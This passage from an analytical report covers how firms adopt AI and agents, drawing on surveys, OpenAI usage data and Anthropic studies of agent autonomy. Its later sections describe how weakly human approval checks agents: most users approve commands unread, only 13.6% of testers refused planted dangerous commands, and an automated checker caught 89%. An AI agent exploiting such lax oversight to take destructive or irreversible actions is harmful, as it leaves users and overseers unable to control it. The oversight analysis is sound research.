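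Bonney and colleagues also reported whether workers used AI for their own tasks, mainly writing, looking things up and analysing documents. Workers did so at 23% of firms, or 41% weighted by employment. Since only 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function, at least about one firm in twenty must have had workers using AI while reporting no such use itself. The two kinds of use also seem to affect jobs differently. Firms that used AI in more functions, and invested more in changing their operations, were more likely to have cut jobs. After accounting for these factors, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found no significant link between workers' own use of AI and job cuts.

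Surveys of workers and executives give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census results with two such surveys. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, though only 12% used it daily. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to executives, firms that use AI employed 78% of workers.

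| What the survey counts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function (Census) | 18% | Late 2025 |
| The same, weighted by employment (Census) | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Workers using generative AI for their jobs | 41% | November 2025 |
| Workers at firms using large language models, according to executives | 54% | November 2025 |
| Workers at firms using any kind of AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 |

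Allen attributes most of the disagreement to which firms the surveys count. About 90% of the firms that answer the Census survey have fewer than 50 employees, compared with 38% in the executive survey. But weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only from 18% to 32%, closing 14 points of a 60-point gap.

Allen suggests several other causes. Census respondents may think the question is about substantial use, because the Bureau originally designed it to measure that. About a tenth of them said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. Executives may feel pressure to say their firm uses AI. The executive survey also listed seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, and a list can remind people of things they wouldn't otherwise have counted.

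Judging by the figures for workers, the Census survey seems to miss some AI use. If 41% of workers use generative AI at work, the firms where at least one person uses it must employ at least 41% of workers. Bonney and colleagues estimate that these firms do employ 41% of workers, but that could be right only if almost everyone at them used AI. Either workers overstate their use, or the person who fills in the Census form often doesn't know what colleagues are doing.

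Payment records can measure AI adoption without relying on what people know or will admit. Ramp, which provides company cards and bill-payment software, counts how many of its customers pay for an AI product. As of September 2026 more than half of them did, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* used an earlier figure of 46.6% to argue that official estimates were far too low. But firms that choose Ramp may be unusually keen on new software, and a payment shows only that a firm has a subscription. The records also miss free tools.

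Adoption of AI can be high even when people use it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the previous three years.

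### Whether friction takes firms by surprise

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to be using AI in six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares their answers with what happened. TechInformed (2026) reports that businesses in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. Adoption then exceeded expectations for a time. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

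Firms in finance and professional services expected less growth in AI use than occurred, even though security reviews and legal liability ought to cause the most unexpected delays in those sectors. Businesses as a whole also slightly underestimated their future AI use in the next round. In late April 2026, 23.0% expected to be using AI within six months, and by the beginning of November 25.0% were.

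So there is little sign that unforeseen obstacles keep upsetting firms' plans to start using AI. Obstacles that firms foresee can still slow them down. An insurer that knows its lawyers will take eight months can build that into its planned starting date, but it still starts eight months later than it otherwise would. Mistaken predictions can also cancel out in the totals, as when one firm abandons its project and another adopts AI unexpectedly.

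The forecasts are also easy to fulfil, because a single subscription makes a firm an AI user. A manager may correctly predict that the claims department will be using AI by spring, but be wrong by years about when it will let an agent pay claims.

### From using AI to depending on it

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used the annual reports of 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025 to find firms where AI does more than help with the occasional document. A program extracted every paragraph that mentioned AI. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then scored each company from 1 to 5 for each year, and the researchers checked and refined the scoring by hand. A score of 1 meant the company showed no sign of using AI, 2 meant it was exploring the idea, 3 meant it had put AI into particular products or processes, 4 meant it had AI in production with explicit expectations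 of savings or revenue, and 5 meant AI was deeply embedded across the business.

In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, up from a combined 5% in 2022. Two-thirds of the companies with deep integration were technology companies. In software and services, 70% of companies scored 5, but no bank or insurer did. Most banks (85%) and insurers (61%) scored 3.

Annual reports are a useful source because American law forbids materially misleading statements in them, which discourages exaggeration. The results also agree fairly well with other data on which industries lead. Industries' average scores correlated at 0.76 with the Census figures and 0.87 with Ramp's figures for 2025.

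But the scores partly measure what a company chooses to tell investors about AI's financial effects. Yu and colleagues gave Fiserv, a payments firm, a score of 3, which they label "pilot", although it said it was already using AI in customer service and to combat fraud. A system that helps decide which payments look fraudulent can have a lot of influence over customers, even if the company never mentions how much money it saves. The fact that no banks or insurers received the top score is therefore good evidence that they hadn't rebuilt their businesses around AI by 2025, but weaker evidence that AI had little influence on their decisions.

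Among technology companies, profit margins followed a shallow J-curve like the one Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described for productivity. The average margin was 14.4% at a score of 1, fell to 12.4% at 3 and reached 17.4% at 5. Yu and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this pattern, and companies that were already very profitable could have found it easier to invest. Yu and colleagues found no clear link between a company's score and its revenue per employee.

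### Counting agents separately

Most adoption surveys don't distinguish an agent that can change a database from a chatbot that corrects spelling. One exception is the British government's first AI adoption survey, from 2025, which Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026) summarises. The survey found that 16% of businesses used AI. Of these, 85% used text tools such as ChatGPT and 7% used agents, so about 1% of all British businesses used agents.

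The second survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), is based on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. The share using AI had doubled to 32%, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026).

The best recent figures on agents come from British finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey in October 2026. Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 answered detailed questions about agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Productivity and coding agents were the most common.

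The regulators also asked what the agents could do, and firms could report more than one kind. Of the firms, 80% used agents that support people's decisions, 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, and 22% had agents with more freedom that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% expected to be using agents within a year to make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

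Most of these firms had reached the stage on the insurer's path where an agent can recommend a decision, and nearly half had let one take some action. Very few had let one settle a claim. The regulators cautioned that the results describe only the firms that took part. Firms that finish a long questionnaire about AI may also be better organised than those that don't.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. This seems to contradict the previous survey, but the two probably define autonomy differently. An agent that resets a password whenever a customer passes an identity check acts without approval, so one researcher might call it autonomous while another might say it only follows fixed rules.

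Survey results also differ on how many firms have moved beyond trying out agents. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey, reports that over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents but only about 21% had moved past the pilot stage. The 21% figure is compatible with the British figure of 80% if many firms count a coding agent in one department as a deployment. The law firm suspects that most of the 21% were young financial technology companies using agents with regulatory rules and risk limits already built in.

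Ready-made agents do seem to require less absorptive capacity. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, financial firms reported using generative AI and agents more widely than older kinds of machine learning. The report suggests that the newer tools need less engineering because vendors package them. Cohen and Levinthal expected this of innovations built into equipment. So far, though, financial firms have mostly used AI for internal work such as automating office processes and analysing data.

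Even the British survey doesn't show who makes the decisions in practice. An insurer whose claims handlers accept every recommendation at a glance would report that its agent supports human decisions. In the Census data, 66% of firms using AI said it only helped with existing tasks, and this insurer could truthfully say the same. Firms may not know how often their staff overrule an agent. Of those that completed the British survey, 94% had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring.

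### How long the lag is, and whether it is shrinking

If executives are right, then within three years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, more than half of American workers were employed by firms that used large language models. But the Census figures suggest that almost four years after the release, most firms with at least 250 employees were still not using AI in any function.

The lag between large and medium-sized firms is easier to estimate. Use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in early 2026 to 40.7% in October. Firms with 100 to 249 employees reached 33.5% in October. If use among the larger firms rose steadily, it passed that level in about April, which puts the medium-sized firms about six months behind. Firms with 50 to 99 employees had reached only 27.9% by October and were more than eight months behind.

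Only the minimum lag is known for deeper uses of AI, because many firms have not reached them yet. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the typical large company outside the technology sector had AI in some products or processes but had not reached production as Yu and colleagues define it. In British finance, almost no firm has yet given agents wide freedom to act.

To find out whether adoption is speeding up, we can estimate the slope, b, of the logistic curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn. Two observations are enough for a rough figure:

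b = [ln(P₂ / (K − P₂)) − ln(P₁ / (K − P₁))] / (t₂ − t₁)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the percentages of firms using AI at times t₁ and t₂, in years, and K is the ceiling. The table uses K = 100, which assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. The British figure for firms with ten or more employees comes from the Office for National Statistics, as reported in The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026).

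| Firms | Period | Share using AI | Slope (b) per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, in producing goods or services | October 2023 to October 2024 | 3.7% to 6.0% | 0.51 |
| US, in producing goods or services | October 2024 to October 2025 | 6.0% to 10.0% | 0.55 |
| US, in any business function | November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | 0.50 |
| S&P 500, scoring 4 or 5 | 2022 to 2025 | 5% to 21% | 0.54 |
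| UK, ten or more employees | 2023 to 2026 | 12% to 35% | 0.46 |
| UK, government telephone survey | 2025 to 2026 | 16% to 32% | 0.90 |

At a slope of 0.5, adoption takes about eight years to rise from 12% to 88% of firms. Hybrid corn took half as long in Iowa but longer in Tennessee. At that rate, half of American firms would be using AI by about the end of 2028.

The American slope hardly changed over three years in which AI improved greatly. More firms started using AI each year, but that happens early in any S-shaped curve. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that better AI does little to speed up adoption by the typical firm, and it counts against the expectation that better models will shorten the lag for everyone.

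Some evidence suggests faster adoption. If only 60% of American firms will ever use AI, the first three slopes become 0.53, 0.59 and 0.61, a slight acceleration. Adoption among the largest American firms rose at a slope of about 0.7 in 2026. The British telephone survey gives an even steeper slope, but it compares only two rounds of interviews, and the Office for National Statistics found much slower growth over a longer period.

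The lag may also be shorter for firms that already use AI. In the Bank of England's surveys, 58% of financial firms used some kind of AI in 2022 and 75% did in 2024. By 2026, 80% of those that answered the detailed questions had agents, a much newer technology. Different firms answered each survey, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the idea that firms do much of the preparation for their next AI project during their first.

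The Census Bureau counts a firm as an AI user regardless of what the firm uses AI for or how much authority it gives the AI. For example, an insurer would give the same survey answer after starting to use a chatbot to draft letters, after replacing it with an agent that settles bicycle claims, and after raising the agent's settlement limit from £1,000 to £20,000.

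## Whether absorptive capacity explains who uses agents most

Any firm can buy the leading AI models soon after they come out. If absorptive capacity matters, how much a firm uses them should depend on its own capabilities, such as how well it is managed and what it has already invested in skills and processes.

### Well-managed firms in Britain

Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *More than just plug and play*, using a survey of British firms with at least ten employees. The survey excludes financial services firms, including insurers. They gave each firm a management score for 2020 and checked whether it was using AI in 2023, which makes it unlikely that AI had caused the good management. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how a firm deals with problems, how many performance indicators it tracks, how it sets targets, and how it trains and promotes staff.

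Among 1,292 firms that considered AI relevant to their business, about a third used it, and better-managed firms were more likely to do so. A firm with the best possible management score was 24 to 27 percentage points more likely to use AI than a similar firm with the worst. Firms' scores usually differ by much less, and a typical difference of one standard deviation was associated with a difference of about four percentage points in the likelihood of using AI.

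So management matters a little, but it is a poor predictor of whether any one firm will use AI. The average management score was 0.61 among AI users and 0.59 among non-users. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user would score higher than a randomly chosen non-user only about 54% of the time.

Coyle and colleagues argue that AI makes special demands on managers, because the same score didn't predict the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment. It did predict the use of cloud computing, but less than half as strongly as it predicted the use of AI. The table gives the difference in the probability of use between a score of 0 and a score of 1. The last column also counts firms that said the technology didn't apply to them as non-users.

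| Technology | Share using it, where relevant | Effect of management, where relevant | Effect with the other firms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 32% | 26 points | 21 points |
| Cloud computing | 93% | 12 points | 30 points |
| Specialised software | 93% | 1 point | 30 points |
| Specialised equipment | 89% | 2 points | 16 points |
| Robots | 40% | −2 points | 7 points |

The result for software is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly every firm that considered specialised software relevant already used it, leaving few non-users to compare. When firms that didn't consider the technology relevant are included, management predicts software use better than AI use. Robots are a fairer comparison, because most firms that could use them didn't, and management made little difference either way. AI use therefore seems to depend on good management more than robot use does, but perhaps no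 more than the use of other software does.

The last column may also be the better test of absorptive capacity, which by Cohen and Levinthal's definition begins with recognising the value of outside knowledge. Half of the firms said AI didn't apply to their business. Many were probably right, but some may be badly run firms that have never looked into AI, and the main analysis leaves them out.

An agent begins to gain influence when a firm moves it from pilot to routine use. In one of the study's checks, the management score didn't distinguish firms that used AI from firms that were only testing it. The estimate is imprecise, but it gives no sign that good managers are better at getting AI out of the pilot stage.

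Tracking performance indicators and setting targets predicted AI use most clearly. *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses* (Poquiz and Nguyen, 2026) suggests that these habits give departments a common language for agreeing who does what. The full study also raises the possibility that firms that already monitor their staff closely want AI to help them do more of it. Among firms with several sites, those where headquarters alone decided on new products were about six percentage points less likely to use AI. That fits Cohen and Levinthal's warning about relying on a single central gatekeeper, though the firms may also have differed in other ways.

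Poquiz and Nguyen warn against overstating the findings. AI was much newer than the other technologies in 2023, so the study may partly have measured how hard it is to adopt anything new. It also recorded only whether a firm used AI, not how much, and few firms had agents at the time.

### Who buys AI for the whole company

More recent American evidence comes from OpenAI's own records. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of the chatbot that an organisation buys and administers centrally. The paper links its accounts to the finances of listed American companies and compares 417 adopters with 11,784 companies that had no such account. The analysis of who used it and for what draws on 1,764 organisations and over 17 million messages, all from the sixth month after adoption.

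The median adopter had 2,934 employees and spent $113 million a year on research, compared with 424 employees and $10 million at other companies.

To separate earlier investment from size, Chatterji and colleagues added up what each company had spent by 2021 on research and on selling, general and administrative costs. Economists often use the second category as a rough measure of organisational capital because it includes much of the cost of training staff and designing procedures, though it also includes advertising and office rent. Among companies of similar size in the same broad industry, those with twice as much accumulated selling, general and administrative spending per employee were about 1.4 percentage points more likely to adopt in a given year. This is a sizeable difference, since only about 3% of the companies in the sample were adopters. For twice as much research spending,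 the difference was about 0.3 points.

However, the estimate for selling and administration halved and lost statistical significance when the team excluded technology and other research-heavy industries. The evidence on research also conflicts with the British data. Cohen and Levinthal thought firms build absorptive capacity largely by doing research, yet in a subsample of around 450 British firms, those that did their own research were about 11 points less likely to use AI. Most of the British firms had fewer than 100 employees, so research may play a different role in them than in a large listed company. Either way, research spending doesn't reliably predict which firms will take up AI.

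The comparison group is also weak because a company without ChatGPT Enterprise may be using Anthropic's Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. Larger companies bought ChatGPT Enterprise more often but used it less per employee.

Chatterji and colleagues also measured organisations' usage after they signed up, by counting output tokens, the fragments of words that a model writes. The total increased sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and fourfold among organisations that had adopted by the start of that period. For every 100 tokens at the start, 600 were added, 300 of them by existing customers, so about half of the growth came from organisations that an adoption survey would already have counted.

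Use accelerated in early 2026 among all customers at once, regardless of how long they had had the product. If the growth came from gradual learning inside each organisation, we would expect the earliest customers to have sped up first. Better models or new features are a more likely cause. So improvements in AI may deepen its use among firms that already have it, even though these improvements have done little to speed up adoption by the typical American firm.

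### The same agent in three settings

Nearly all of that use involved the ChatGPT chatbot. The most direct evidence on agents comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which compares people using the same agent in very different surroundings. OpenAI designed the agent, Codex, for programmers, but it also edits documents, analyses data and does other office work. Its weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026.

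The team divided users into people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an employer, and OpenAI's own staff. Software sorted their requests by type, so the researchers didn't have to read them.

| June 2026 | Personal accounts | Employers' accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of either product who used Codex in the past four weeks | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
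| Codex users who ran several agents at once in the past week | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |
| Codex users who used a saved "skill" in the past week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Token shares make agents look more widespread than they are, because agents generate far more text than chatbots. If one person on a team generates 100,000 tokens with Codex and nine others generate 1,000 each with ChatGPT, Codex accounts for 92% of the team's tokens, although only one person in ten uses it. Among engineers at OpenAI's corporate customers, Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens but only 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens. For legal staff, the two figures were 17.6% and 1.9%.

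On average, OpenAI's own staff still use agents very differently from users elsewhere. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the average engineer at the company generated 99% of their tokens with Codex, and the average lawyer or recruiter more than 85%. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's capability mattered, use would be similar wherever the same model was available. They conclude that use also depends on access to files and systems, managers' expectations, staff skills and how a firm reviews the work.

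Organisational friction can't be the only cause, because people with personal accounts don't need approval from a legal or security department, yet they used agents least. Many of them probably want a recipe or help with a letter, which a chatbot can provide. An employer may delay its staff with a security review, but it also gives them the files and long tasks that make an agent worth using.

Changes within OpenAI are more informative, because the employer and the kinds of job stayed the same. Until August 2025, the average employee generated less than 10% of their tokens with Codex. The average engineer passed 50% by December. In January 2026, legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. Codex's share of their tokens rose slowly to about 20% by early April, then to about 75% within a month.

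During those months OpenAI ran training sessions and collected feedback to get every department using Codex. The product was also improving, but that can't be the whole explanation, because legal staff at other companies could use the improved product and mostly didn't. OpenAI's lawyers may have changed so quickly because their colleagues had already worked out how to use the agent, much as Mansfield expected of railways that bought diesel locomotives late.

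Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI used agents in the second half of 2025 much as its corporate customers did in mid-2026. That puts the customers roughly six months to a year behind. This lag is short by historical standards, and a firm could close it quickly if its staff changed their habits as fast as OpenAI's lawyers did. But this is only a lag in use, and a firm may take much longer to let agents act without approval.

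Johnston and colleagues come closest to observing absorption itself in their data on skills, which are saved sets of instructions that coworkers can share. An insurer could write a skill that lists the signs of a suspicious claim, and every handler's agent could then apply it. Writing down a firm's own rules is part of what Zahra and George called transformation. The share of all Codex users who used a skill in a given week rose from 5.4% to 26.6% between March and June 2026. However, some of these skills came ready-made from OpenAI, and using one that handles PDF files takes very little knowledge of how the firm works.

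### The gap between heavy and typical users

Usage has also become more uneven among OpenAI's corporate customers. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, a series of reports on business use, ranks customers each month by output tokens per active user. In January 2026, firms in the top tenth generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as firms in the middle tenth. By June, the ratio had risen to 8.3.

The analysts choose a new top tenth of firms every month, using the same measure that defines the gap, so the gap doesn't show that the same firms are leaving the others behind. Suppose an insurer uses agents to rewrite its claims system in January, and a bank does the same in June. Each firm is in the top tenth for one month, so there is a gap in both months even though neither firm stays ahead. Small firms may also reach the top easily, because one enthusiast among five users can raise the average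 a lot.

The differences between customers did grow, probably in large part because of agents. OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, which used a stricter definition of the leading firms, attributed only 36% of their lead to the number of messages they sent and most of it to longer and more complex work. A few firms that start delegating long tasks to agents can therefore use far more tokens than other firms without sending many more requests.

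Leading firms had also done more to connect AI to their own work. In a typical week, 21% of their users used plugins, which can link an agent to company data and software, compared with 9% at typical firms. Such connections are a complementary investment, so the difference supports the theory of absorptive capacity. But plugin use was only a little over twice as common at leading firms, while the gap in tokens was more than eightfold.

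Differences between industries don't explain the gap either, because it was large within every industry OpenAI examined, ranging from 5.3 times in manufacturing to 11.7 times in information and technology.

Payment records from Ramp provide a check that doesn't rely on OpenAI, and they show that spending is even more concentrated. The journalist 许 reports in *AI交易裂缝扩大* that 1% of customers account for 80% of business spending on Anthropic and OpenAI in these records. But a customer can be in that 1% because it is big, or because it builds the models into a product it sells. The company behind the coding tool Cursor, for instance, buys a lot of Claude usage for its own users. Such a company may be good at absorbing AI, but the size of its bill doesn't measure that ability.

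### Work, money, staff and rival products

Comparing lawyers only with other lawyers removes some, but not all, of the differences in the work people do. A lawyer at OpenAI may spend the day on software contracts, while one at an insurer prepares for court. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) examined whether business departments turned to the most advanced models faster when those models had improved more at their kind of work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), the correlation across 19 departments was 0.34. Squaring that figure suggests that improvement at the relevant tasks accounts for about 12% of the differences in growth in use. But with so few departments, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.7, so differences in what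 AI can do for each job may matter a lot or hardly at all.

Cost may also explain who uses agents most. OpenAI doesn't limit how much AI its employees use, whereas its customers have to consider the bill. In the Ramp records, venture-backed start-ups spend $76 per employee per month on AI, more than ten times as much as firms owned by private equity. An insurer whose owners want lower costs might understand agents well but use them little because it has decided they aren't worth the price, even though it has the absorptive capacity to use them.

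OpenAI also hires people who are interested in AI, and its lawyers can ask the engineers who built the agent for help. This advantage is harder to classify, because knowledgeable colleagues are part of a firm's absorptive capacity. If OpenAI's lawyers learned faster because of them, Cohen and Levinthal's theory explains the difference, but an insurer can't gain the same advantage by buying more licences or shortening its security review.

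The figures for outside firms may be too low because they count only OpenAI's products. An engineer at a bank who writes code with Anthropic's Claude Code all day and asks ChatGPT an occasional question would be counted as not using agents. OpenAI's staff presumably have much less reason to use a competitor's agent, so some of the gap between them and everyone else could come from which company's products they use.

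OpenAI owns nearly all the data on agents, and outsiders can't check how it selected or classified them. Everyone who worked on the Codex study was an OpenAI employee or a paid contractor. The company also gains if its customers think they are falling behind, and *Enterprise signals* includes advice on how to catch up by using more of OpenAI's products. The figures may still be accurate, and the academic papers state many of their own limits, but no independent study has yet measured agent use in comparable detail.

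### How much of the difference is friction

The gap is widest for legal staff. Codex wrote more than 85% of the average lawyer's tokens at OpenAI and 1.9% at other companies, a difference of at least 83 percentage points. Access to better models explains little of it, because OpenAI sells the same models to its customers. Organisational friction doesn't explain all of it either, because some outside lawyers use another company's agent, some have little work that suits an agent, and some have employers who don't want to pay for one.

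The best clue to the size of friction is how OpenAI's own lawyers changed their use of the agent. In January 2026 they had free use of it, expert colleagues and an employer that wanted them to use it, but they generated almost none of their tokens with it. Four months later, the share was about three-quarters. Better software for people who don't write code caused some of this change, and training and new habits caused some of the rest. If lawyers with these advantages were slow to start, friction is probably a large part of why lawyers elsewhere have barely started.

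Friction thus seems to explain a substantial part of the gap, but nobody can yet put a percentage on it. Corporate customers were six months to a year behind OpenAI in mid-2026, so friction is unlikely to have delayed the typical customer by more than that relative to OpenAI, unless OpenAI's use of agents is a poor guide to how other firms would use them without friction. The many firms that aren't customers may be much further behind.

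The evidence is weaker for absorptive capacity itself. OpenAI's legal department can't have become much better at learning between January and May. It already had the ability, but the product and the company's training effort changed. In Britain, where researchers measured something closer to a lasting capability, firms that differed by a typical amount in management differed by only four points in adoption. An ordinary firm that makes the effort may therefore catch up faster than its past record suggests.

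A vendor could test this by offering a random half of its corporate customers the training and unlimited use that OpenAI's staff receive, and the other half nothing new. If lawyers in the first group were soon using agents for most of their AI work, friction and price would explain most of the gap. If they still used agents for only 5% of it, the nature of their work would be a better explanation.

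Such an experiment would need a better measure of value than tokens. 许 reports that business spending on AI hardly grew in August and September 2026 even though token use kept rising, because prices were falling. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), Ramp's economist puts the rise in AI spending in October at only 1.65%. Businesses were getting far more output from AI but were not willing to pay much more for it.

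Token counts are an even weaker measure of control. Only 60% of exchanges with Codex involved an outside tool, so some of the 99.8% at OpenAI was ordinary conversation. At an insurer, an agent that refused an injury claim in fewer than ten tokens would exercise more control than one that wrote a 20,000-token market report nobody opened.

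## How much authority agents receive once they are in use

To find out how much authority people give agents, researchers need to see when people approve an agent's actions, interrupt it or leave it alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the most detailed study of this so far, analysed millions of interactions with the company's models from late 2025 and early 2026.

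### What programmers allow

Some of the data came from Claude Code. At the time, it asked by default for permission before each action, such as changing a file or running a command. Users could instead switch on full auto-approval. Those who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with about 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops), and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic thinks experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary instead of approving each step in advance.

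This is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean that someone caught a mistake. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The comparison may also exaggerate how much individuals change. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been comfortable with auto-approval from the start.

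The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns became much longer. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, and it then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests two reasons for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have changed the mix of work, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. If the second is right, holiday projects may also explain part of the earlier rise.

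Claude Code use among Anthropic's own staff is better evidence that people intervene less when an agent improves. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, the success rate relies on Claude's own judgment of which tasks had succeeded.

Users kept more control over what to do than over how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people typically made about 70% of planning decisions, while Claude made about 80% of execution decisions. This split fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deciding and executing. Experts, who were best able to judge the work, delegated more with each instruction than novices did. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from experts,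 compared with five from novices.

### Risky and irreversible actions

In the other part of the February study, Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls from companies that build Claude into their own products. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as sending a message or looking up a record. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible.

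Claude did this classification too. Researchers who checked its work found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figure is probably below 73%. But some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

The 0.8% figure is a share of actions rather than tasks, so it can be low even if many tasks include an irreversible action. Suppose an insurer's agent takes 125 actions on each claim, such as opening the policy and comparing builders' quotes, and the last is sending a final refusal. Every claim then includes an irreversible action, even though such actions make up only 0.8% of the total.

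People were also less involved in harder work. They had some form of involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, but mistakes in complex tasks are also the hardest to notice afterwards.

Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. No other field accounted for more than a few per cent, so the averages mostly reflect work that people can test before anyone relies on it. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2 out of 10 for autonomy, while those that traded cryptocurrency scored 7.7, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

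### When a program approves the actions

Six months later, Anthropic largely stopped asking users for permission. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans began running in "auto mode" on 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. In this mode, a program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. In October the company announced that most of its other apps would follow.

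Anthropic justified the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

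The company ran this test to support its own product. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, and someone protecting their employer's customer database might read more carefully. Even so, the catch rate of 13.6% would have to be much higher for such approval to count as a strong safeguard.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's requests. That rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness, because a careful reviewer should also approve nearly everything if nearly everything is safe. But the results with planted commands suggest that many users weren't reading the requests. Users were more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. People seem to pay more attention when deciding what the agent should do than when deciding whether to run the next command.

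An agent whose user approves commands without reading them already has most of the influence that auto mode formally grants. The new default therefore increased agents' authority much more than their influence, and it may have made them safer. It also removed a limit quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature as a preview in March, and less than five months later it was the default for millions of potential sessions. Large organisations kept the old default at first so that their administrators could review the change, but in August Anthropic planned to switch them within about a month.

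### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded in February that there was a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they were given in use. It cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In practice, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

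Anthropic warns that these figures aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and a model might finish the same job in 20 minutes. A short turn may mean that the agent had finished. A 50% success rate is also far below what most firms would accept before leaving an agent alone. The Decoder, a news site, noted that Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI similarly claim that models can do more than people ask of them. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all benefit if customers believe this.

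If there is an overhang, people may be prudently holding agents back because failures have serious consequences. Alternatively, agents may already be reliable enough, but users have yet to realise it. In the first case, users will grant more authority only when agents become more reliable or mistakes become easier to fix. In the second, authority can grow quickly without any new AI model, as it does in the simple model when the adoption lag shrinks.

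The length of Claude Code's longest turns rose smoothly instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a better model. This supports the idea that users gradually came to trust the agent with work it could already do, although users were attempting harder tasks and the product was improving, which could also explain a smooth rise.

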